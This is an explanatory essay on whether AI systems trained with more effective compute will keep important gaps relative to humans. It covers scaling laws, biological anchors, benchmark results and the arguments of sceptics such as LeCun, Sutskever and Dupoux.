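# Whether AI systems trained with more effective compute will remain weaker than humans in important ways

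## Effective compute and what counts as a gap

Whether AI systems trained with more effective compute will remain weaker than humans in important ways is an open question in AI forecasting. These systems are mostly large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and now also write software, solve mathematical problems and operate computers. They have improved as developers used more computation, or compute, to train them. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, OpenAI used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, roughly seventy times more at each step. Algorithms improved over the same years, so developers achieved more with each operation. Some forecasters expect this combined growth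 to make AI better than people at everything that matters. Others expect lasting weaknesses, such as slow learning or clumsiness in the physical world.

How much of that disagreement is about facts depends partly on the definition of effective compute.

### How the quantity works

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by a factor for how much more efficient algorithms have become since a reference date. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay by Anson Ho, explains the factor with a curve of capability against training compute. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute, which shifts the curve to the left, and the factor is the size of that shift. "Algorithm" is used loosely here, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better data and training techniques.

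Suppose a developer trains a new model with 5 times the compute of its last one and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient. The new model has 5 × 3 = 15 times the effective compute. Forecasters usually convert such multiples into orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A 15-fold increase is about 1.2 OOMs (log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18), of which 0.7 come from the extra compute and 0.5 from the algorithms. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same 15-fold increase for one year of AI progress. At that rate, a millionfold increase, or six OOMs, takes about five years.

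Of the two factors, the algorithm factor is much less certain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (confidence interval 5 to 14 months). That is an efficiency gain of a little under 3 times a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6 times a year when he holds data and model size fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Ho now guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Using 1.6 and 60 in the worked example gives a range of 0.9 to 2.5 OOMs a year.

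Some of this spread comes from measuring different things. MIRI tracks the model that matches a given level of capability with the least training compute. That model may need so little because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation does not give a developer a better model than the best one it already has, so a large fall in the compute needed to match existing capabilities is poor evidence about how fast the leading models improve.

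### Where the compute goes

Developers spend compute at three stages. The first and broadest is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its billions of numerical weights, to make the right token more probable. The model learns facts, grammar and some reasoning because they help with prediction.

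Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. In the older version, the score is based on which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's work, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running the model's code against tests. RLVR is the best-known way to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

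More compute also improves a model's answers during inference, when the finished model is run, for instance by letting it reason for longer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a hard school mathematics contest. According to Forethought, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and also with the logarithm of inference compute.

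Effective compute, as defined above, covers only training. If a weakness disappears because every user can afford a hundred times more reasoning per question, the improvement did not come from effective compute. The distinction matters somewhat in practice because the supply of inference is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying compute capacity had grown 2.6 times.

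The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, further complicates the accounts. A bare model turns an input into an output, but in a harness the same model, with the same weights, can run the code it writes, read the error message, try again and keep notes for the next session. Ho and colleagues exclude enhancements made after pre-training, such as search and prompts for step-by-step reasoning, from their estimate. Epoch AI lists a rough estimate that a single post-training innovation usually helps as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that reinforcement learning or tools can be expressed as an efficiency gain at all. His doubt is reasonable, because a model that can run code is doing something different from one that cannot, and it is odd to describe that difference as a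 saving in training compute. A report that "AI" fails at some task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness and the inference budget.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

For pre-training alone there is a well-known formula. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed it along with a model called Chinchilla, which gave the law its name. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, as the replication study *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) describes, and fitted

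$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, a measure of prediction error that rises as the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the error due to the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the error due to finite data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the fitted constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

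Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the size term about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so multiplying both N and D by ten requires a hundred times more compute. This halves the sum of the two terms, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but doesn't change E, the part of the error that scaling can't remove.

The formula also tells a developer how to divide a fixed budget C. One replaces D with C/6N, differentiates the loss with respect to N and sets the result to zero, a derivation that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out in full. The best model size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), about C^0.45, and the best amount of data as about C^0.55. These are close enough to equal that model and data should grow together, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier models such as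 GPT-3 had only one or two. By the estimate of Ho and colleagues, correcting the split cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models of the time, so a better division of the same budget itself counts as a gain in effective compute. (The ratio of 20 minimises training loss and nothing else. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more data, because it is cheaper to run.)

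Ho and colleagues build their formal definition of effective compute on the same equation. They replace N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially with the year of publication even when the physical quantities stay fixed. Effective compute is derived from their product. Better algorithms shrink the size and data terms but do not change E, which their preferred fit drops because their data were not enough to estimate it reliably. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the equation has no term for overfitting, the harm from showing a large model the same limited data too often. It proposes a formula that reduces to Chinchilla's where data is plentiful and the model sees it once.

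More important here, L measures prediction error, not skill. It averages over all tokens, so a model can lack an ability that affects only a few of them, such as noticing that a plan has failed, with almost no effect on the average. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and notes that Hoffmann and colleagues checked their conclusions on such tasks for that reason. In those checks, Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic and professional subjects, more than 7 points above the earlier and larger Gopher. Lower loss and higher scores went together in that case, but the formula doesn't provide a way to convert one into the other.

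The algorithm factor also depends on whether performance is measured by loss or by skill. Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about one six-hundredth of the training cost. He tentatively attributes a factor of 8 to training on curated educational text instead of pages linked from Reddit. He stresses that the comparison uses those tasks rather than prediction error, which this kind of data may improve much less.

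### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that AI will stay weaker than people in important ways could mean any of the following:

- **Scale-only claim:** gaps will last if developers merely enlarge today's methods, with more compute, more data and bigger models.
- **Step-by-step claim:** gaps will last even as developers go on improving those methods in the usual way.
- **Any-AI claim:** gaps will last for any AI that anyone builds, by whatever method.

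The any-AI claim entails the other two and is by far the hardest to defend, because its defenders have to explain why no machine could do what a brain does. Forethought observes that the human mind reaches general intelligence without an internet's worth of data, which means that much more efficient learning is possible, and that a different architecture might scale far better than current ones.

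The definition of effective compute makes it easy to confuse the scale-only claim with the step-by-step claim. Suppose that today's models cannot retain a skill they pick up on the job, and that in 2029 a laboratory finds a training method that fixes this. The laboratory estimates that the old method would have needed a thousand times more compute to match the new one. One forecaster records three more OOMs of effective compute and concludes that effective compute closed the gap. Her colleague replies that bigger versions of the old models kept failing and that closing the gap took a new idea. They agree on the facts, and both can be right, because he is defending the scale-only claim while she is denying the step-by-step claim.

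Effective compute includes future improvements in algorithms, so sceptics have more to prove than they may realise. If they proved that no affordable scaled-up version of present models will ever learn on the job, they would have shown that scale alone won't fix the problem at any budget that matters. They would still have to show that no series of algorithmic improvements will fix it either.

One such change came in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which displaced an older design, the LSTM. Ho and colleagues estimate that the switch was equivalent to 7.2 times more compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. However, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that such gains depend on the scale of compute and on the algorithm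 used for comparison. A sceptic in 2016 who said that larger LSTMs would never write useful software may well have been right, but the switch to transformers made the claim irrelevant, even though Ho and colleagues' central estimate puts that switch at less than one order of magnitude of effective compute.

The conversion also breaks down if the old method's performance would level off below what the new algorithm achieves. No amount of compute would then make up the difference, so the efficiency factor is undefined. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, rules this out by assuming that some very large amount of compute would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the ideas of 2020, where AGI means AI that could readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Better software then only lowers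 the amount needed. Davidson lists this among his framework's notable assumptions, and it is a reasonable simplification for a forecasting model. But anyone who adopts it has already granted that enough scaling would close every cognitive gap. Byrnes has no reason to grant that, because he expects a new paradigm to succeed language models. He could accept the scale-only claim, and perhaps the step-by-step claim, while rejecting the any-AI claim.

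### Which humans, and which gaps

"Weaker than humans" needs a comparison group. The usual candidates are the median adult, the working professional and the best expert in a field. The median adult suits abilities that nearly everyone has, such as finding things in a stranger's kitchen. The professional is the natural choice for questions about jobs, and is the one Davidson uses. The best expert matters where a few exceptional people account for much of the progress, as Redwood Research thinks they do in AI research.

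Whether AI is compared with the median human or the best one can change the answer by years. In a blog post, Redwood Research considers a profession of two million people whose skill follows a normal distribution. Someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and five above is just past the best person in the field. Redwood guesses that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds around 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, going from the median to the best would take about four OOMs, or three and a half years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Redwood describes the post as speculative, and the 1.2 figure relies on exam and contest scores. The estimate also assumes that the ability improves with compute, which people who expect a lasting gap in that ability deny.

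AI abilities will also improve unevenly. Redwood expects AI to be far better than people at some subtasks by the time it competes with top experts across a whole profession. Forecasters call this unevenness jaggedness. A capability gap is therefore always a gap in a particular task, relative to a particular group of people. It is lasting if it remains after large further increases in effective compute.

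A gap is important if it holds back a job, AI research or the wider economy, though many lasting gaps would not matter much. A job is held back when AI does most of the work but a person is still needed for the rest. Davidson says AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year. His cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber making sense of what he sees.

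Redwood Research's test for AI research is whether progress would slow by less than 5% if all but five or ten of the people were removed, after a little time to adapt. If it would slow by more, the AI still lacks something important, even if the missing skill looks minor on a benchmark. For the economy as a whole, Davidson weights each cognitive task by its value in 2020. AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks might add about $10 trillion a year to world output, but his best guess is that AI able to perform them all would take four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. The same weakness can matter by one of these tests and not by another. For example, clumsy robot hands would leave work such as plumbing to people and hold back a good part of the economy, but would barely slow research that people do at a computer.

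## The case that scaling closes the gaps that matter

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, expects AI to become what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes his definition, which requires a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would use a computer as a remote employee does and work alone for days or weeks, asking questions when needed. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Jack Clark, one of its founders, confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view.

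The definition covers only work that a person could do from a desk, so Amodei could be right even if robots stay clumsy. It allows almost no lasting gaps in that work, since a system that lost track of its plan after two days would not qualify. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's date is very unlikely, but that systems at least this capable are more likely than not to arrive within ten years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued a similar view in a 2021 essay, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He asked what people could build with the methods of 2020 if they had a trillion times more compute. His candidates included an enormous language model and an agent trained on a vast range of games, and he thought at least one of them would probably transform the world. Karnofsky cites the essay in *Forecasting transformative AI* to support the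 claim that much less compute could easily be enough.

### Sutton and Gwern

The view has its roots in two essays. One is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. It describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods, mainly search and learning, then overtook the handcrafted ones because they could use more computation as it became cheaper.

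A year later, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen applied the idea to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to GPT-3. A model trained to predict text learns the easy regularities first, such as spelling and grammar. The remaining errors are harder to remove. If a recipe uses the last egg in step two, for example, the model has to keep track of the eggs to predict that step six won't use another. Gwern claims that ever larger networks, trained on enough varied data, will learn such abilities because that is the easiest way left to reduce the error. On this view, the last small reductions in loss come from learning to reason.

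A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that AI's intelligence has risen with effective compute, and that developers are on course to increase it another 1,000 to 10,000 times by the end of the decade. AI should therefore improve about as much again as it did over the previous three years, when it went from failing to count to ten to winning mathematics competitions. Another commenter objected that this merely extends a trendline. The reply was that trendlines have a good record in areas such as computer chips and solar panels, and an especially good one in AI.

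Sutton himself doesn't think language models are the way to get there. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate people, have no real goals and cannot learn from the consequences of what they do. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He therefore accepts something close to the scale-only claim, but he rejects the any-AI claim because he is confident about scaling general learning methods.

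### The argument from the brain

A more ambitious argument doesn't depend on any trendline:

1. Human intelligence comes from a physical organ that performs a finite amount of computation.
2. The processes that produced it, a childhood and the evolution before it, were finite too.
3. So some finite amount of computation is enough to produce human-level intelligence.
4. So a large enough training run should produce it.

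The first three steps are hard to deny, unless the brain does something that no computer can imitate. The fourth follows from them only with a further premise about what training can find.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put numbers on the argument. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with Amodei as one of two technical advisers. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and used six "anchors" from biology to answer. Epoch AI summarises her medians and the weight she gave each one:

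| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network; up to 1,000 seconds of experience show whether a change helped | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with 1,000 to a million seconds (12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with a million to a billion seconds (32 years) | 10^37 | 20% |
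| Genome | Brain-sized computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six are much too low.

The evolution figure takes the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 operations a second. Some 10^21 such animals over about 10^16 seconds gives 10^41. For the neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, Cotra uses

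$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the computation the model performs for each second's worth of human experience. She puts it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. KP^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, where the constants K and α come from theory and experiment. H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. It is very short for predicting the next word but may be years long for running a company.

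H was her biggest uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. It could be years because transformative work may need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations. But many long tasks break up into short ones, which is the argument for seconds or minutes. Karnofsky gives the example of an essay, which a model can write by repeatedly adding a good next sentence, without practising on whole essays.

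In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing her report, Cotra warned that her estimates were very much in flux. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, finds that her largest error was in algorithmic progress, for which she had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Her medium-horizon median is eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3, a gap that would take twenty years to close at the rate she expected and about eleven at the actual rate.

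The same essay credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from compute and that effective compute would remain a usable measure of it. This is a success for the scaling view. But while she has been proved right about how fast effective compute grows, nobody has yet observed how much of it is enough.

### Can training find what evolution found?

Step four depends on an unstated premise, that present methods, given enough compute, can learn whatever humans gain from evolution and a lifetime of learning. The lifetime anchor shows that this is a large assumption. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. GPT-4's training took twenty times that, yet GPT-4 plainly did not match a 32-year-old professional. Cotra set her median for this anchor ten thousand times higher than the raw figure, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient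 than their natural counterparts.

A better explanation of the shortfall, I think most defenders would agree, is that a child doesn't start from nothing.

A newborn's brain has learning rules and instincts that evolved over a very long time. Anyone who relies on the lifetime anchor assumes that researchers have found, or soon will find, a learning method about as good. The evolution anchor does not require that assumption, and its median estimate is ten trillion times higher.

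Even 10^41 FLOP may be too low for a real rerun of evolution. Storing text for a language model takes almost no compute, but rerunning evolution also requires simulating the environment the animals live in. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list estimates of 10^45 to 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth. They also list a correction of up to six orders of magnitude for a selection effect, since Earth may have been lucky and only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the estimate. These estimates can support the claim that some finite amount of compute is enough, but they are too far apart to set a budget.

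Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded MIRI, rejected the whole method. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, he expected a paradigm change that couldn't be expressed as a saving in compute, just as no amount of money could have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. The essay concludes that no such change had occurred by early 2026. Yudkowsky didn't expect lasting gaps either, because he thought that if deep learning proved slow, people would find something better first.

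Karnofsky responds to the common complaint that AI only recognises patterns and doesn't truly understand. He doubts that the distinction is deep, since people's understanding also often fails in unfamiliar situations. He also complains that sceptics haven't defined true reasoning precisely enough to predict which tasks will be hard for AI. He adds that if one weakness were holding back progress, a sustained effort by well-funded researchers might well fix it.

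That last reply is the most persuasive of the three, but it changes the argument, because it relies on researchers finding what is missing, whereas step four relied on a bigger training run. The argument from the brain is therefore very strong against the any-AI claim and weak against the scale-only claim. Its force against the step-by-step claim depends on how large a discovery is still needed.

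### What an order of magnitude buys

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers a more direct test, based on what models have done. He estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 1.2 standard deviations of human professional ability. He derived this mainly from exams that both people and models had taken. He converted each model's percentile into standard deviations from the human average, assuming a normal distribution, so the 50th percentile is zero and the 84th is one. Then he subtracted GPT-3.5's result from GPT-4's. The gain was 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus.

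He rounds this to about one standard deviation and puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which gives 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations per order of magnitude. Reasoning models give a similar estimate. The steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each raised performance by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a school mathematics contest, and each probably used around ten times more effective compute in reinforcement learning.

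Two rougher comparisons give higher numbers. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, passed through the top of the human range at a rate that suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM. In humans, one standard deviation of brain size is about 12% more volume and is associated with 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A tenfold increase in volume is about twenty such steps (1.12^20 ≈ 10), which would mean 6 standard deviations of IQ. Greenblatt trusts the AI record more, but the brain comparison raises his estimate.

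The correlation between brain size and IQ is probably only weak evidence for scaling. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* points out that human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, while human abilities vary enormously, so most of the variation must come from something else. Harmful mutations that make neural signals noisier are one candidate. If so, bigger brains may go with higher IQ partly because both reflect good general health. The essay also considers an explanation that favours scaling, which is that near the irreducible loss, a tiny reduction in error may make many more tasks possible.

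The 1.2 figure is only part of the gain Greenblatt expects from an OOM, which he thinks would also allow three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast. He guesses that AI would add six OOMs in the first year after it took over AI research. That would improve a system by about seven standard deviations, taking it from just below the best human researchers to about six standard deviations above them.

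Greenblatt's caveat about uneven profiles matters more here than his error bars. All these figures come from exams, contests and a board game, which AI was getting good at, so their average is weak evidence about the abilities that improve slowest. The best professionals are five standard deviations above the median. Closing that gap takes about four OOMs at 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, but it would take twenty-five for an ability that gained only 0.2. Greenblatt partly answers this by arguing that a capable system usually has several routes to a goal, so a weakness in one domain may not hold it back much. For example, a model that judges distances badly by eye can write a program to measure them. It is harder to see how a system would work around poor judgement about which goal to pursue.

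### Barriers that fell

Defenders of scaling can also point to tests that people built to be hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The best AI score was 3% in May 2025, and OpenAI reported 95% in September 2026. This is OpenAI's own figure, so it deserves somewhat less trust than one verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation has since added ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar interactive games.

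FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, the best model in 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the others.

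Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, asks expert-level questions across many academic fields. Leading models scored below 10% at first. By November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. This record is weaker evidence of progress than the other two. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed, which guaranteed low initial scores, and they later cut the set from 3,000 questions to 2,500. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers.

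Even with these caveats, the gains are large and fast. Anyone who cited ARC-AGI-2 or FrontierMath in mid-2025 as evidence of a lasting gap was proved wrong within a year and a half.

### Training for the test

Sceptics answer that developers train for the tests they know about. When OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the first version of ARC-AGI in December 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. OpenAI also paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, though Epoch AI held some back. A high score after such preparation is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score without it, though none of this is cheating, since the practice puzzles are meant to be used this way.

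The choice of tests creates a further bias. A good benchmark has short, self-contained questions with answers that a program can check, and these features also make a task easy to train on with RLVR. Work that takes months and has no agreed answer rarely becomes a benchmark. So the list of barriers AI has overcome comes largely from the tasks it was most likely to master. In a 2020 passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra worried that researchers could directly optimise for narrow, well-defined benchmarks but not for a transformative task. In late 2025, Redwood Research expected a gap of perhaps a few years between AI saturating the main software benchmarks and fully automating engineering at an AI company.

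Defenders of scaling can accept nearly all of this and use it to support their own case. If developers close a gap whenever someone measures it, a sceptic who describes a weakness precisely enough to test has shown them what to train next. Developers can build practice tasks, train on them and check the result, and AI may come to do much of that work. Redwood Research adapted a timeline from *AI 2027* to show what Anthropic's forecast would require. In that timeline, AI labour helps close the last gaps in AI's skills faster, and models come to need much less data to master a new domain.

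How widely this reply applies depends on how hard the task is to practice. Karnofsky concedes that giving an AI a huge number of tries at the key task may be prohibitively difficult. A million attempts at a one-minute task add up to about two years of experience, which developers can run in parallel. For a one-year task, the total is a million years, and if the outcome depends on real customers or patients, more compute won't make it arrive sooner.

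The number of gaps matters too. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten finds coding assistants superb at writing a Game Boy emulator, which has thousands of public examples, and hopeless with decades-old proprietary software that nobody outside the company has seen. This is one user's impression from early 2026, and newer models may well do better. But almost every employer has similar software, and no laboratory will build a benchmark for each one. To close those gaps, a model has to apply skills from its general training or learn them on the job.

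## The case that scaling leaves gaps open

Many sceptics doubt that today's models can do either of those things well, and they expect larger versions to have the same trouble. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, some blame the architecture of language models and others blame how developers train them. Both groups think evolution gave people some basic ingredient of intelligence that a model can't get from text. The article describes this as a hunch and concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

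### Predicting text

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, attributes the gaps to language models' architecture and what they learn to do. Next-word prediction works well when the next word is fairly predictable. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that this is why language models excel at programming and mathematics, but said that most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report.

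A model that has to predict every pixel in a video of a tree in a storm must predict how each leaf will move, which is impossible. The useful fact, that a branch is about to fall on a car, may affect only a small part of the picture. LeCun wants models to predict a compressed description of the next scene that omits details like the movement of each leaf. He calls this design the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). The aim is a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it.

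The argument for a lasting gap is that an agent has to foresee the consequences of its actions in order to plan, and if text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and handling things, more text won't supply it. LeCun's favourite example is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, in all conditions.

The illustration doesn't support the premise very well, because self-driving cars are not language models. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, and it still makes odd mistakes. This suggests that present methods learn slowly from any kind of data, including the sensory data LeCun recommends. He would reply that a better architecture would learn more from that data, but showing this would require results from such an architecture.

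LeCun's argument mostly predicts weakness in physical tasks, unless office projects also depend on a good model of cause and effect. Supporters of world models suspect that they do, because a project such as entering a new market requires someone to break it into steps and foresee where each one leads. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture.

LeCun's argument supports the scale-only claim, at least for language models. It supports the step-by-step claim only if developers can't fix the defect by gradually adding video, prediction of consequences and planning to their existing systems. LeCun rejects the any-AI claim, since he has started a company to build the missing part.

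### Learning that engineers do for the model

A second proposed explanation for the gaps is the training procedure. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that people do most of an AI system's learning for it. Engineers choose the data, decide what the model should predict, design the rewards and set the order of the training stages. Once they release the model, it learns essentially nothing from its own experience.

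The paper divides learning into two kinds. System A learns from observation, as babies do when they learn to tell apart the sounds of their own language. Pre-training on text is an example. System A works well with very large datasets, but it has no way to select the data it needs next, and it struggles to distinguish causes from correlations because it only uses observations. System B learns from action, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it needs an enormous number of attempts and a clear measure of success.

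Learning by watching and learning by trying, which Dupoux and colleagues call System A and System B, can each make up for the other's weaknesses. A child who has watched many jars being opened has far fewer movements to try, and each failed attempt shows her what to look for next time. System A supplies a compact description of the situation and predicts what each action will do, while System B collects more informative data. The learner also needs a controller, which the paper calls System M, to decide when to watch, when to try and when to practise in imagination. It would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and connect or disconnect the other parts accordingly. In language models, engineers make these decisions in advance.

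The argument for a lasting gap rests on what the paper calls domain mismatch. Real life changes over time and keeps producing cases that the training data did not cover. A larger training set makes these surprises rarer but can't eliminate them. People handle those that remain by learning on the spot.

This is a good argument for the scale-only claim. If a model's weights never change after release, making the model larger won't change that. (Models can still use what is in their current input, so "learns nothing" is too strong.) The argument supports the step-by-step claim much less well, because the paper lists pieces of System M that researchers have already built. Some programs request the examples they are least sure about, and others generate practice tasks at the edge of their ability. Combining such pieces looks like ordinary algorithmic progress. AI systems may also take over the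 engineers' part, choosing data and designing training for their successors. The whole operation would then learn without people, even though no single model would learn as a child does.

### Generalising from practice

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the basic problem with models is that they generalise far worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He said today's models resemble the first, to an even greater degree. He suspected that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why a model with excellent scores can fix a bug,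 introduce another and then bring back the original.

If a model is skilled only at tasks close to those it has practised, more training widens the range of tasks it does well but leaves it weak outside that range. Sutskever expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then stall. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to research, with bigger computers.

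This clearly supports the scale-only claim, but it doesn't obviously support anything further. Sutskever's first age of research produced the transformer, which forecasters counted as more effective compute, and they would count a similar invention the same way. Sutskever rejects the any-AI claim, since he expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

His examples are anecdotes, but some theorists have tried to explain why models would generalise badly. They argue that generalising well beyond familiar cases requires rules with variables. Someone who understands how to reverse a list can reverse one of any length, whereas a trained network may have learned many separate shortcuts that work only for lists like those it has seen. One reply is that the brain is also a finite network of cells, so if finite networks couldn't reason with variables, people couldn't do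 science.

The theorists answer that how a system learns matters more than what it is made of. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The brain probably learns in some other way, so the two could end up organised quite differently. The comparison with brains therefore doesn't defeat the theorists' argument. But their answer doesn't show that gradient descent can't find general rules, which would have to be true for the gap to last.

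### Scarce data and costly compute

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) assesses the field every five years. A 12-person panel under the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge wrote the 2026 report, which came out in November. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that it is running into limits on data and compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) explains that new, high-quality data is running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

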